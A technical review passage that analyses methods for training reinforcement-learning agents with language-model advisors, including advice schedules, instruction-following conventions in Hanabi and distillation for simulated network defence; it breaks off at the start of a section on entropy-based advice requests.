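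Zhou and colleagues compared soft and hard advice only on DivergedDoorKey, a task they designed to show the value of soft advice, so the result may not hold on the other tasks. The size of the benefit may also depend on how they collected the hard advice. Cross-entropy is linear in the advisor's probabilities, so if the model gave a fresh reply on every visit to a state, hard advice would average out to the same target as soft advice, and soft advice would only reduce noise. If the model instead gave one fixed reply per state, hard advice would pull the student toward a single door.

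Soft advice also reflects how consistent the model's replies are, not how likely they are to be right. If all ten replies suggest the red key, it gets a probability of 1, and soft and hard advice are identical.

### Three kinds of advisor error

Zhou and colleagues sort the language model's mistakes into three groups:

- Incorrect advice can be carried out but makes the task fail, such as walking into lava.
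- Inefficient advice can be carried out but wastes steps, such as exploring further after finding both the key and the door.
- Inconsistent advice cannot be carried out, such as picking up a second key while still holding the first.

The paper gives no count of each kind of failure, but the average lengths of the attempts give some indication. On LavaDoorKey, the advisor's attempts averaged 16 steps and the student's 37, probably because many of the advisor's attempts ended early in lava. On ColoredDoorKey, the advisor's attempts averaged 91 steps and the student's 36, which suggests that the advisor often wandered until time ran out.

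Learning from reward corrects some of these errors faster than others. Walking into lava ends the attempt with no reward, so the difference from a successful attempt is large. But ten unnecessary steps lower the value of a later success by only about 10% with the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhou and colleagues used, so the student may need many attempts to learn to avoid them.

Inconsistent advice may not reach the student. According to the appendix, the "pick up" option first drops whatever the agent is holding, so the option itself would correct the mistake with the second key.

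### Whether the student corrects its advisor

Zhou and colleagues attribute the student's higher scores to its ability to correct the advisor's errors using reward. The results on three of the four MiniGrid tasks fit this explanation, but the hand-built options also contributed. "Go to" finds a route with A*, a standard path-planning algorithm, and "explore" scans the unknown part of the room row by row. By copying these moves, the student learns competent navigation from human-written code, regardless of what the language model contributes.

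The baseline in the middle column of the table used no language model. Its network learned from reward how much weight to give each option. Its final success rate was within two percentage points of the LLM4Teach student's on SimpleDoorKey and ColoredDoorKey, and higher on DivergedDoorKey. Options and reward were therefore enough to reach a high success rate in MiniGrid, where the language model mainly sped up training. The language model made a larger difference in Habitat, where the baseline succeeded in only 12% of runs by the end of training.

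Some of the errors that the student corrected on LavaDoorKey may have come from the options as well as from the language model's choices. Zhou and colleagues built the options for SimpleDoorKey, which has no lava. A path planner that ignores lava could walk into it even when the language model has chosen a sensible option. Separating the two kinds of error would require counting how often the student departs from the language model's choice in states where that choice is wrong, but the paper reports only returns, success rates and attempt lengths.

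The learning curves are based on only ten test runs per checkpoint. At a true success rate of 90%, each point has a standard error of more than nine percentage points, so the curves cannot show exactly when the student overtook its advisor. The table is much more precise for MiniGrid, where the student leads by 36 to 56 points. In Habitat, the student leads by seven points, but the standard error of that gap is nearly as large, so the lead is uncertain. More test runs would not show how much students vary between training runs, and Zhou and colleagues do not state how many students they trained for each task.

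### Changing the schedule

Zhou and colleagues varied the schedule only on ColoredDoorKey. They tried a constant weight of 0.1 that ended at iteration 2,000, a linear decrease from 10 to zero over either 1,000 or 2,000 iterations, and the decrease with a plateau. Only the schedule with the plateau succeeded. They think a student's policy becomes unstable for a while after the advice stops, and that a period of weak advice makes the change easier.

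Another possible reason is that the schedule with the plateau spends nearly 1,100 iterations at a weight below 1, while the straight schedules spend only their last 100 or 200 there. During those iterations, reward can reshape the policy while some advice still keeps the student close to behaviour that earns reward. The constant schedule spends even longer at a low weight, but its pull was perhaps too weak at the start to bring the student to the door. In kickstarting, a straight fall to zero worked well, so the plateau is not always necessary.

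Every schedule in this comparison removed the advisor by iteration 2,000, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether the student would have done worse if the weight had stayed at 0.1 permanently.

### Why the iteration number is not enough

The weight λ depends only on the iteration number and some constants, not on the student's or the advisor's return, so the same schedule can end too early on one task and too late on another. The weight reached zero at iteration 2,000 on all four MiniGrid tasks, although the advisor succeeded in 100% of runs on SimpleDoorKey and 37% on another task. On SimpleDoorKey, the student still failed in 3.6% of runs 8,000 iterations after the weight reached zero. On DivergedDoorKey, a student could in principle overtake its advisor within a few hundred iterations, but the weight would still be above 5 at iteration 500.

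Zhou and colleagues suggest starting the plateau when the adherence loss stops falling and removing the advisor after twice as many iterations. This ties the schedule to the student's progress, but a flat adherence loss shows only that the student is no longer getting closer to the advisor. The student may have found something better, or it may be unable to learn the rest. To find out which of the two performs better, a designer has to compare their returns on the same tasks, and some later systems set the weight from such comparisons.

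### The recipe since 2025

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TeLL-Drive*, applied the recipe to simulated driving. The student chooses among five manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left, and GPT-4o-mini advises it during the first 10% of training. In place of a weighted penalty, the student maximises the critic's estimate of future reward subject to a limit:

KL(π_student, π_advisor) ≤ σ

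The limit σ starts small and grows. In the two-action example, a reverse-KL limit of 0.41 lets the better action reach 45%, just as a weight of 0.25 does. A limit above 2.30 has no effect. Unlike a weight, a limit needs no adjustment when a designer rescales the rewards.

The student succeeded in 88% of left turns at an intersection without traffic lights (74% for the best competing method), 91% of motorway merges (83%) and 100% of runs on a four-lane road (88%). It also beat its own advisor in all three scenarios and needed about 0.004 seconds per decision, compared with four to six seconds for DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model does the driving. However, part of the student's network learns to reproduce the advisor's choices and stays in place after training. Xu and colleagues did not compare different ways of loosening the limit, so it is unclear whether the gradual loosening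 is responsible for the results.

Researchers now use the same kind of schedule when the student is a language model. *STEPS* (2026) keeps the teacher's weight at 0.5 for ten training steps and lowers it to zero by step 40. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) never removes the teacher. It lowers the teacher's weight from 1 to 0.1 over 80 steps and raises the weight on reward from 1 to 2, so the ratio between them falls from 1 to 0.05. When the researchers held both weights constant, average success on household and shopping tasks dropped from 83.9% to 74.1%. Most of that drop came from their smallest student, whose success in the simulated shop fell from 86.7% to 49.2%. The average loss across the other five combinations of student and task was about four points.

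The right moment to stop imitating varies even among similar students. In *RetireOPD*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the student stopped getting closer to its teacher between steps 50 and 90, depending on the model and the task. Gradually reducing the advice can also fail. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that in a simulated computer network, a student trained this way started well but then fell back to the level of a student that had never received guidance.

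Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, compared dropping the teacher partway through training with keeping it, which the LLM4Teach experiments did not do. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer medical questions, rewarding it for meeting written criteria. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that could also read the criteria. At step 200 they split the training into several branches from one checkpoint. By steps 360 to 390, the score had risen by 5.1 points in the branch without the teacher, 4.1 points in the branch that reduced the teacher's weight and 2.9 points in the branch that left it unchanged.

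The teacher was still far ahead at that stage, scoring 90.5 with the criteria in view, compared with the student's 40.4 at step 140. An advisor can therefore hold a student back even when it is much better than the student, at least when it has information the student will never see. In such cases, waiting for the student to overtake the advisor would mean pulling the student toward the advice forever.

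Zheng and colleagues also compared different times for removing the teacher. They set one with a rule that ends imitation once the adherence loss has almost stopped falling, the same signal that Zhou and colleagues recommended for starting the plateau. This rule removed the teacher at step 171, and the student scored 46.8 on the final test. Students whose teacher was removed at preset steps 140 and 200 scored 45.8 and 46.4. A student that kept its teacher throughout scored 44.2, and one that never had a teacher scored 42.2. Each schedule had only one training run, so the differences of a point or less between the three removal times could easily be chance.

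## A card game in which following the instruction is part of the aim (instructRL)

Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, pulls an agent toward a convention that a person has described. A higher test score was enough reason to drop the teacher for the medical student in *RELAY*, but a higher training score is not enough reason to drop the instruction here, because it doesn't measure how well the agent will do with a human partner.

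### Equally good policies that do not fit together

Hu and Sadigh designed Say-Select, a small game with two players and five balls, each worth +1 or −1. Alice can see the values, but she can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob is blindfolded and either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1, so he should end the game once no +1 balls are left.

In the obvious code, "3" means ball 3 and a repeated number means stop. But the pair would score just as well if "3" meant ball 5, as long as both players used the same code. There are 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls, and they all earn the same reward. An agent that trains in self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, settles on one by chance. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) cites the philosopher David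 Lewis's account of such a code, or convention, as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem.

Language models do not reliably agree on which convention is natural. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which is the best choice when the two have no agreed code. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog and treated that as the natural reading. With a shared list of general principles for coordination, the models consistently revealed the animal for a safe 5 points, rather than the 10 they could have earned if they had known each other's code.

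### From an instruction to a prior policy

In Say-Select, the instruction to Bob is "I should select the same number as my partner". A program adds Alice's latest number in words, and GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, assigns a probability to each continuation (1 to 5 for the balls and 0 for quitting). These probabilities form the prior policy.

This prior is incomplete because GPT-J could not work out when to quit. Bob's own policy also receives the number before the latest one, and he learned from reward to quit when Alice repeats a number. With an adherence weight of 0.25, the pair reached the intended convention in all ten training runs. Alice had no instruction and learned from reward alone, but the obvious code was the easiest for her to learn because Bob already leaned toward it. Training without the prior also produced pairs with perfect scores, but their codes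 would make little sense to a person.

Bob learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return Q(s, a) to expect after action a in state s. An ordinary Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. InstructQ, the version with an instruction, chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + λ · log p(a | s)

The agent uses the same rule to predict its next action when it updates its estimates, but it does not add the log-prior to the reward. Q therefore still estimates only the game points scored by an agent that lets the instruction decide between actions with similar values.

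InstructPPO, the other version, adds a KL term to PPO. The printed objective adds λ · KL(π‖p) to the return that training maximises, which would reward the agent for moving away from the prior. The policy loss also adds the term, but training minimises that loss, so there the term penalises moving away from the prior, as the method requires.

### Hanabi with instructions

Hu and Sadigh's main experiment uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, and the players try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Hints are limited, and three misplayed cards end the game with a score of 0.

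A hint can mean "play this card" or "keep this card", and a player who confuses the two may lose the game. Experienced players often use colour hints to mark cards to play and rank hints to mark cards to keep, though the reverse works equally well.

People rely heavily on such conventions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) replayed 425 games from a public Hanabi site and calculated the probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The actual failure rate was 26.2 percentage points lower than these probabilities implied. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card people played failed 5.3% of the time. The site's community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on them less.

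For the colour convention, Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction to play cards when the partner names their colour, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. They swapped the words "colour" and "rank" to get the other instruction. GPT-3.5 answered questions such as whether to play the card at position A after a particular hint. An action scores 1 if "yes" is more probable than "no", and 0 otherwise. The prior is a softmax of β times these scores, which makes each recommended action e^β times as probable as an action that scores 0. Every legal action has a probability above zero, so the KL penalty never rules one out.

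The model's input contained only the partner's last action, not the cards or the rules. Hu and Sadigh rounded the model's probabilities to 0 or 1 because the raw values contained irrelevant preferences, such as favouring one card position over another. The short descriptions also kept costs down. The researchers asked 3,852 questions per instruction, once before training, and spent about $200 on model fees for the whole project.

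In instructQ, β was 1 and λ started at 0.15, so a recommended action initially got a bonus of 0.15 over the others. It would still lose to any action that should earn at least that much more. For comparison, a successfully played card is worth one point. Hu and Sadigh halved λ every 50,000 training batches, and the bonus was below 0.01 in the last fifth of training. In instructPPO, λ fell from 0.05 to 0.01 and stayed there for the last two-thirds of training.

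All agents started from a policy that plays a card only when the literal information shows it is safe, so they could already play Hanabi but had no strong conventions to unlearn. The table shows their average self-play scores over three training runs.

| Algorithm | No instruction | Colour instruction | Rank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.78 | 23.92 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 | 24.10 |

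The instructions lowered scores by at most 0.18 points but clearly changed how the agents played. The ordinary Q-learning agent used both kinds of hint to mark playable cards, whereas the instructed agents strongly favoured the kind named in their instruction. This is a larger-scale version of the tie in the two-action example.

### What the human partner has to know

Ten people each played three games in random order. They played one with the ordinary Q-learning agent, one with either the colour agent or the rank agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other of those two agents after reading its instruction.

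| Partner | Average score (standard error) | Games lost | Average when not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 (3.35) | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 (3.23) | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 (2.18) | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column follows from the other two, because a lost game scores 0. Nearly all of the improvement came from losing fewer games, since pairs that avoided three misplays scored about 20 points in every condition.

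Training the agent to follow an instruction did not help people who had not read it. The instruction is useful when the partner knows it and the agent's behaviour matches it. The study cannot show how much the matching behaviour contributes, because nobody received a description of the ordinary agent's habits. Such a description might have helped too, although a policy that mixes both kinds of hint is harder to sum up in a sentence. The researchers also wrote the instructions before training, so participants adapted to the agents' conventions rather than choosing their own.

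Each condition had only ten games, so one more lost game would lower its average by about two points. The gap of 10.9 points between the two instructed conditions is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

People and agents might instead develop a convention as they play. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of language models developed conventions while describing images to each other, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than human pairs. With a human partner, the language models did not adjust their descriptions based on whether earlier ones had worked.

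### Errors in the prior

With the original instructions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as a hand-written rule on every question. The language model therefore added no knowledge of Hanabi beyond what a short program could have supplied, though it saved the person from writing that program.

Hu and Sadigh also tried a simpler wording, which led to 113 wrong answers for colour and 110 for rank, about 3% of the total. Most of the colour errors came after a rank hint, when the model wrongly recommended playing a card. Agents trained on these answers scored 23.75 and 23.71 with partners trained on the original instructions, compared with 23.80 and 23.77 when those partners played with one another.

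In a harsher test, the researchers started with the correct answers, flipped a random share of them and trained new agents on the result. They then paired these agents with agents whose prior had no errors. Scores did not drop noticeably until more than 10% to 15% of the answers were flipped. Beyond that, the rank agents' scores fell sooner than the colour agents' but levelled off higher.

This tolerance probably has two causes. The agent learns to ignore a recommendation that loses more reward than the small bonus adds, and scattered errors leave most of the prior favouring the intended convention. Neither would help if the language model consistently confused "colour" with "rank". The agent would then learn the opposite convention and still score about 24 in self-play, so the mistake would not show in its reward.

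The prior also has to be present during training. When Hu and Sadigh added it to a finished Q-learning agent, self-play scores fell steadily as λ rose. Scores with instructed partners improved only slightly at best, from 21.13 to 21.30 for rank and from 21.86 to 22.04 for colour. One likely reason is that the value of a hint depends on how the partner will read it, and the finished agent's estimates are based on a partner that plays the way it does.

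In this test, scores between agents were also a poor predictor of scores with people. The unmodified Q-learning agent earned more than 21 points with agents that followed an instruction it had never trained on, but only 9.80 with people. The agents had all started from the same policy, which probably made them unusually compatible.

### Conventions from human games and from code

Newer work covers much richer conventions than "colour means play". In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained bots to imitate more than 147,000 human games that followed the H-group conventions, a large system that experienced players share. They then improved the bots by self-play with a KL pull toward the cloned policy. The pull had a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, and the reward term had the rest. In three-player games, this raised self-play scores by about 14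 to 16 points, to around 21, and the bots still predicted human moves nearly as well as before.

These bots can stand in for people when researchers test new agents. The language model DeepSeek-R1, which chose its own moves without any Hanabi training, averaged 5.43 points in two-player games with them. Adding a description of the conventions to its prompt raised the average to 9.91. In three-player games the description made almost no difference, with scores of 14.38 and 14.62. Each figure comes from only 100 games.

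Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, used language models to turn the beginner level of the H-group conventions into a program that plays Hanabi. A model had two hours to read the rules, write the program, and improve it through trial games. The researchers then trained a neural network by self-play while it imitated the program, with an adherence weight of 0.2. The adherence loss is the cloning loss on the program's chosen action, in the states that the network reaches. Unlike GPT-3.5's yes-or-no answers, the program can take into account what happened earlier in the game.

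The results below are for two-player games and a program by GPT-6 Astra. The Will-Hanabi bot is a community-built program that follows the same beginner conventions.

| Agent | Self-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO student, no conventions | 24.48 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program written from the conventions | 21.53 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| PPO student that also imitates the program | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

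Imitating the program lowered the student's self-play score by 0.2 points but raised its score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than 17. The student also did better than the program with every partner in the table. A finesse is a move in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card first. In three-player games, the student and its copies completed 45% of the available finesses, compared with 32% for the program and none for PPO without conventions. All the partners were bots, and Chirra and colleagues caution that the results do not establish safe or effective coordination with people.

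### When to drop the pull

If advice is only a means to reward, a designer can drop it once the student earns more without it. The distillation loss in *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) serves this purpose in Hanabi, where a language model helps a Q-learning agent learn faster and play better. Dropping the advice on that basis would be a mistake in instructRL. The agents started from a competent policy, while no language model of the time could play Hanabi at human level, so a rule that removed the advisor as soon as the student outscored it would have removed it before training began. That would have left the ordinary Q-learning agent, which scored slightly higher in self-play but lost five games out of ten.

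The five-player results of Chirra and colleagues show that self-play scores can mislead even when training keeps pulling the student toward the advice. The student outscored its advisor in self-play, 23.16 to 21.75, but did worse with the Will-Hanabi bot, 20.03 to 20.91. Learning from reward had apparently moved the student away from the convention in ways that still worked with copies of itself. To detect this, a designer has to measure adherence to the convention directly or test the student with a partner that follows it.

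A convention might survive without any pull once both players have learned it, because neither gains by changing it alone. Hu and Sadigh's schedules suggest that a very weak pull is enough late in training, but they never reduced it to zero. Dizdarević and colleagues removed the pull at the start of self-play. Their three-player agent scored only 6.93 with two of the human-like bots, whereas the cloned policy it had started from scored 18.92. The agent also scored only 3.99 with copies of itself, and the researchers report that other training settings avoided this problem. Its low score with the bots may therefore reflect a general collapse in skill as well as a lost convention.

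The weight is harder to choose when following the instruction lowers the reward. *ConventionPlay* (2026) notes that some conventions lead to substantially higher scores than others, and a person may still prefer a familiar one with a lower score. The designer then has to decide how many points familiarity is worth, since the game's reward does not include it.

Instructions can also interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Lin, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual updates then mix up the values of actions under different instructions. Their method corrects the critic's target whenever the instruction changes, so that each value reflects the objective at that time. In their tests, agents complied with most instructions and still performed well on the original task.

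## A cyber-defence agent that got worse when imitation ended

A student can earn less reward after the advice ends, even when the advice was only a means to reward. Konur Tholl of the Royal Military College of Canada and several colleagues had this problem while training small agents to defend a simulated computer network. Their first language-model advisor was mediocre, and the student overtook it after switching to learning from reward. When they improved the advisor, the student copied it almost perfectly but got worse after the switch.

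### The network and its score

The simulator, CybORG's CAGE Challenge 2, has 13 hosts (computers and servers) in three subnetworks. An attacker breaks into the users' machines and works towards an important operational server. At each step, the defender picks one host and one action. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) uses six actions: analyse a host, remove malicious processes, restore the host to a clean state, patch it, isolate it from the network or reconnect it. The student therefore chooses among 78 combinations. Its input is 54 numbers, four for each host and two totals.

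The original simulator only subtracts points. Tholl and colleagues rescaled the reward so that a step without a penalty earns 2.5, and a step as bad as the worst in 100,000 random ones earns −2.5. They did this partly because constant penalties might push a student away from the advised actions early in training. An episode lasts 32 steps, so the maximum score is 80. Scores of 70 and 60 correspond to penalties of about 26 and 52 points on the original scale, so a ten-point gap can mean twice the penalty.

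### Masking and imitation

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) first tested their methods with a small RL agent as the advisor, to save computing time. They trained this agent for only 100 episodes so that students could overtake it. One method was action masking. At each step, the mask multiplies the student's probability for every action except the advised one by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the number is 0, the student has to take the advised action.

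Masking raised scores immediately, but they dropped when the mask was removed. When it was removed gradually, the score fell from about 50 to about 40 before recovering. The mask changes what the student does but does not train its network to choose the same action unaided. Students trained with an adherence loss started badly but reached the advisor's level by about episode 20, while an unaided PPO student needed about 110 episodes. The unaided student caught up with them by about episode 180.

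*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, which appeared in September 2025, combines the two methods and replaces the small advisor with a language model. The mask selects the action, and the adherence loss is the usual cloning loss, −log π(advised action), computed from the student's own unmasked probabilities. Leaving aside a small bonus for varied choices, known as an entropy bonus, the student minimises

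L = σ · L_RL + (1 − σ) · L_adherence

The adherence weight λ is therefore (1 − σ)/σ. The researchers kept σ at 0, which is pure imitation, for 32 episodes and then raised it by 0.25 every eight episodes. This lowered λ to 3, 1, 1/3 and then zero at episode 64, without the plateau that LLM4Teach used.

The advisor was Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on cybersecurity text. It was the best of four candidates, but it scored only 45.5 out of 100 on the researchers' test questions. It tended to protect hosts with "enterprise" in their names before the more important operational server, even when the prompt stated the priorities, so the researchers gave hosts and actions neutral labels, such as "host8" and "action2".

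With this prompt, the advisor scored a little over 50. After the student switched from imitation to reward, it averaged about 59. A second student, which imitated the advisor's probabilities for all actions instead of a single recommendation, averaged about 68, and unaided PPO took until about episode 4,800 to match it. Both students outscored the advisor, so ending the imitation caused no obvious problem.

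### A stronger advisor

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published in July 2026, uses the same model with a more detailed prompt. The prompt tells the model to look for hosts with suspicious files or processes, choose the one closest to the operational server and then pick an action by fixed rules. One rule forbids restoring a host that shows nothing suspicious. These instructions raised the advisor's score to about 70.

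Much of the improved strategy therefore came from people. Tholl concedes in a master's thesis, which describes many of the same experiments in more detail, that a prompt with so many definitions and rules tests the model's ability to extract patterns more than its knowledge of security. The researchers also revised the prompt repeatedly until its score improved, so reward helped to select the advice even though the student's imitation loss doesn't include it.

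The student had 64,910 parameters, about 0.0008% as many as the advisor. It imitated the advisor for 240 episodes, or 7,680 steps, using only the adherence loss, and then stopped learning. The published method includes a full mask, under which the advisor effectively plays and the student learns by watching. But according to the thesis, the researchers left the mask out of this experiment on the 13-host network to check that the student could make the decisions itself. If so, the student chose its own actions while it learned.

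This distilled student stayed at about the advisor's level after the advice ended. It also acts in a fraction of a second, while the advisor needs about 3.7 seconds for each new situation.

The comparison student imitated the advisor for the same 240 episodes and then shifted gradually to learning from reward. The advice's share of the loss fell by a tenth of its initial value every eight episodes, reaching zero at episode 320. The student's score fell during this transition, and in the thesis's version of the experiment the unaided PPO student caught up at about episode 1,200. From then on the two behaved alike, and neither reached the advisor's level within 10,000 episodes.

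In both studies, the student that switched to learning from reward ended up with roughly the score that PPO alone would have reached. That was better than the advisor that scored about 50 but worse than the one that scored 70.

The researchers also trained the unaided student for 50,000 episodes, or 1.6 million steps, to see whether it would overtake the distilled one. Some of its ten runs did, and after about episode 23,000 its average at times rose above the distilled student's, but it never stayed there.

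The distilled student was much steadier, but its policy was fixed once it stopped learning at episode 240. A fairer comparison would also stop each PPO run at its best point and test the saved policy on new episodes. Some PPO runs did better than the distilled student, so a few of their saved policies might too. They would still have taken far more training steps in the simulator, though PPO needs no language model.

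### Seven attempts to prevent the fall

The researchers first suspected that the critic was causing the decline. It learns from reward even while the student only imitates, but almost all its training states follow from the advisor's actions. Once the student starts to depart from the advice, it reaches states the critic has never evaluated. If the critic overestimates the value of such a state, PPO makes the action that led there more probable, even if it was a mistake.

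Measurements from the handover fit this account. Between episodes 240 and 320, the critic's error rose, and its estimates explained less of the variation in returns. The researchers then tried seven changes, one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Give steps that followed the advice extra weight in the critic's training | Same fall |
| Start with a critic from 10,000 episodes of unaided PPO | Same fall |
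| Double the critic's passes over the data during the handover | Same fall |
| Raise the critic's learning rate at first, then lower the rates of both networks | Slower fall |
| Multiply the advice's share of the loss by 0.99 every eight episodes instead of subtracting a fixed amount | Slower fall |
| Stop training the critic after the handover | Sharp drop between episodes 350 and 500 |
| Imitate a distribution over all actions instead of one action | Lower at first, higher after the handover, still below the advisor |

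None of them consistently beat the advisor. The two slower falls may only show that the student had less opportunity to change, since halving the policy's learning rate makes every update smaller, and the multiplicative schedule still gave the advice about a tenth of the total weight at episode 2,000, where the published curves end. The thesis also reports a test in which the fade began only at episode 2,000. This longer period of imitation again slowed the fall under reward without stopping it.

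The thesis reasonably concludes that the critic is not the only cause, but the experiments do not rule it out as a contributing cause. The pretrained critic had learned to predict the reward that follows when an unaided PPO student acts, which differs from the reward that follows when the advisor acts. It was also in place from the start, so training on 240 episodes of the advisor's states may have overwritten some of what it had learned. Extra passes over the data do not give the critic new kinds of state to learn from. A more direct test would freeze the copied policy, make it take occasional random actions, and train the critic on the results before the policy starts learning from reward.

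Another possible cause is that the copied policy rarely tries other actions. According to the thesis, after imitating single actions, the student gave its most likely action a probability of 99.56%, compared with 54.86% for a PPO student after 10,000 episodes. If the first figure is typical, the student chooses a different action about once every eight episodes, which is how often PPO updates the policy. Each update then has only about one example of an alternative to learn from, and the attacker's luck may have affected how it turned out.

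The researchers argue that such a policy is fragile because small changes to the network's raw outputs can greatly shift the probabilities. That seems doubtful in absolute terms, since lowering the favourite action's raw output by 0.1 would reduce its probability only from 99.56% to 99.51%. The damage more likely builds up over many updates, each based on poor estimates of the few alternatives the student has tried.

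Imitating a distribution should help with this, and to some extent it did. But the researchers built the distribution by multiplying the model's probabilities for the word that names the action and the word that names the host, which can create combinations the model would not recommend. Suppose the model gives 60% to patching host A and 40% to restoring host B. After writing "patch", it gives host A nearly all the probability for the next word. The product then assigns 40% to restoring host A and almost nothing to restoring host B. Errors like this could explain part of the lower score during imitation, but so could sampling itself, since sampling from any spread-out distribution means taking the model's first choice less often.

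### Whether PPO was heading for a different policy

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* attributes the fall in performance mainly to misalignment between the advice and the reward. A network may have several good defences, and if PPO reinforces a different one from the advisor's, the student has to unlearn the advice.

This could explain why the student's behaviour changed, but not by itself why the score fell. The researchers scored every agent by the same CybORG reward that PPO was meant to increase. The copied policy scored higher than the one that replaced it, so successful optimisation would have kept the copied policy or improved on it.

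PPO's objective differs slightly from the score because it gives less weight to later rewards and includes an entropy bonus that favours varied choices. The researchers increased that bonus during the handover to help the student improve on the advice, and none of the seven changes removed it. The best policy under this objective might therefore score a little lower, but the bonus was small, and the researchers did not measure how much either difference contributed.

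The reward may also be a poor measure of good defence. *CybORG++* (2024) documents bugs in the original CAGE 2 simulator, including a penalty for compromised hosts that only some types of exploit reliably trigger. The advisor's defence might have strengths that the score doesn't measure. But that would be a reason to distrust every agent's score, and would not explain why one agent's fell.

A difference between two good defences could still matter if the policies between them perform badly. One defence might isolate an infected host, clean it and reconnect it, while another restores the host immediately. A student partway between them might isolate the host and restore it but fail to reconnect it, and so incur the penalty for disrupting the network. PPO would have to pass through such mixed policies to reach the second defence, and might get stuck. On this explanation, the lower score is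 still a failure of optimisation, even though the two defences differ.

The 50,000-episode run also points to optimisation as a cause of the decline. PPO had no advice to unlearn in that run, yet it sometimes reached the distilled student's level and could not stay there. The training settings may be partly responsible, because the researchers had tuned them for students that start from scratch, and each update made 30 passes over only eight episodes of play. Large updates help an untrained policy but can damage a good one. That would fit with the score falling more slowly at a lower learning rate. The researchers did not try much smaller updates, a permanent weak pull towards the advice or a weight that rises again when the score drops.

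### Nine more networks

The researchers repeated the comparison between distillation and unaided PPO on nine networks with 4 to 12 hosts. They adapted the attacker to each network but kept the same advisor and prompt structure. This time they used the mask during distillation, so the students performed at the advisor's level from the first episode. Smaller networks needed less imitation. In the thesis's experiments on the same networks, the advice began to fade after 80 episodes with 4 to 6 hosts and after 240 episodes with 12 hosts.

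Distillation gave students a strong start on all nine networks, but unaided PPO caught up on five of them. With 5 hosts, PPO performed about as well as the distilled student by episode 500. With 7 hosts, it overtook the student at about episode 700, and with 6, 8 and 9 hosts, it matched the student by about episode 1,250. The paper doesn't report PPO catching up on the other four networks, which had 4, 10, 11 and 12 hosts. On all nine, the distilled students' scores varied less between runs than unaided PPO's.

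The paper does not explain the 7-host result. The advisor may have been weaker there because the researchers had developed its prompt on the 13-host network. The thesis reports that students that moved from advice to reward settled at the level of unaided PPO on all nine networks. With 7 hosts, that would put them above the distilled student, so switching to reward would probably have helped there, although it did harm on the 13-host network. Whether switching helps depends on how the advisor compares with the policy that PPO would eventually find, which a designer cannot know in advance.

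The paper presents these results as evidence that the method transfers. They show that the same advisor can help on networks of different sizes with little change to its prompt, but each network had its own student, trained in a separate distillation run. The student from the 13-host network could not run on the 7-host one without changes, because it has 54 inputs and 78 outputs, while the smaller network requires 30 and 42. The actions, the rules and the attacker's general approach also stayed the same across networks. Testing whether the student itself transfers would require a neural network that accepts any number of hosts, and scoring it on computer networks where it had received neither advice nor reward.

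## Asking for advice only when the student is uncertain (SAGE)

Tholl and colleagues had to choose how long each student would imitate its advisor, and students on larger networks needed longer. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (SAGE), by Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), replaces that schedule with a test at every step, so the student asks for advice only when it is unsure what to do. It can therefore stop asking in one part of a task while still getting help in another.

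The advisor is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In most of the experiments it is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The student is a small image-processing network that runs without the advisor after training.

### When the student asks

SAGE measures uncertainty by the entropy of the student's action probabilities, divided by the largest value that this entropy can take:

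H = −(Σₐ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)) / log(number of actions)

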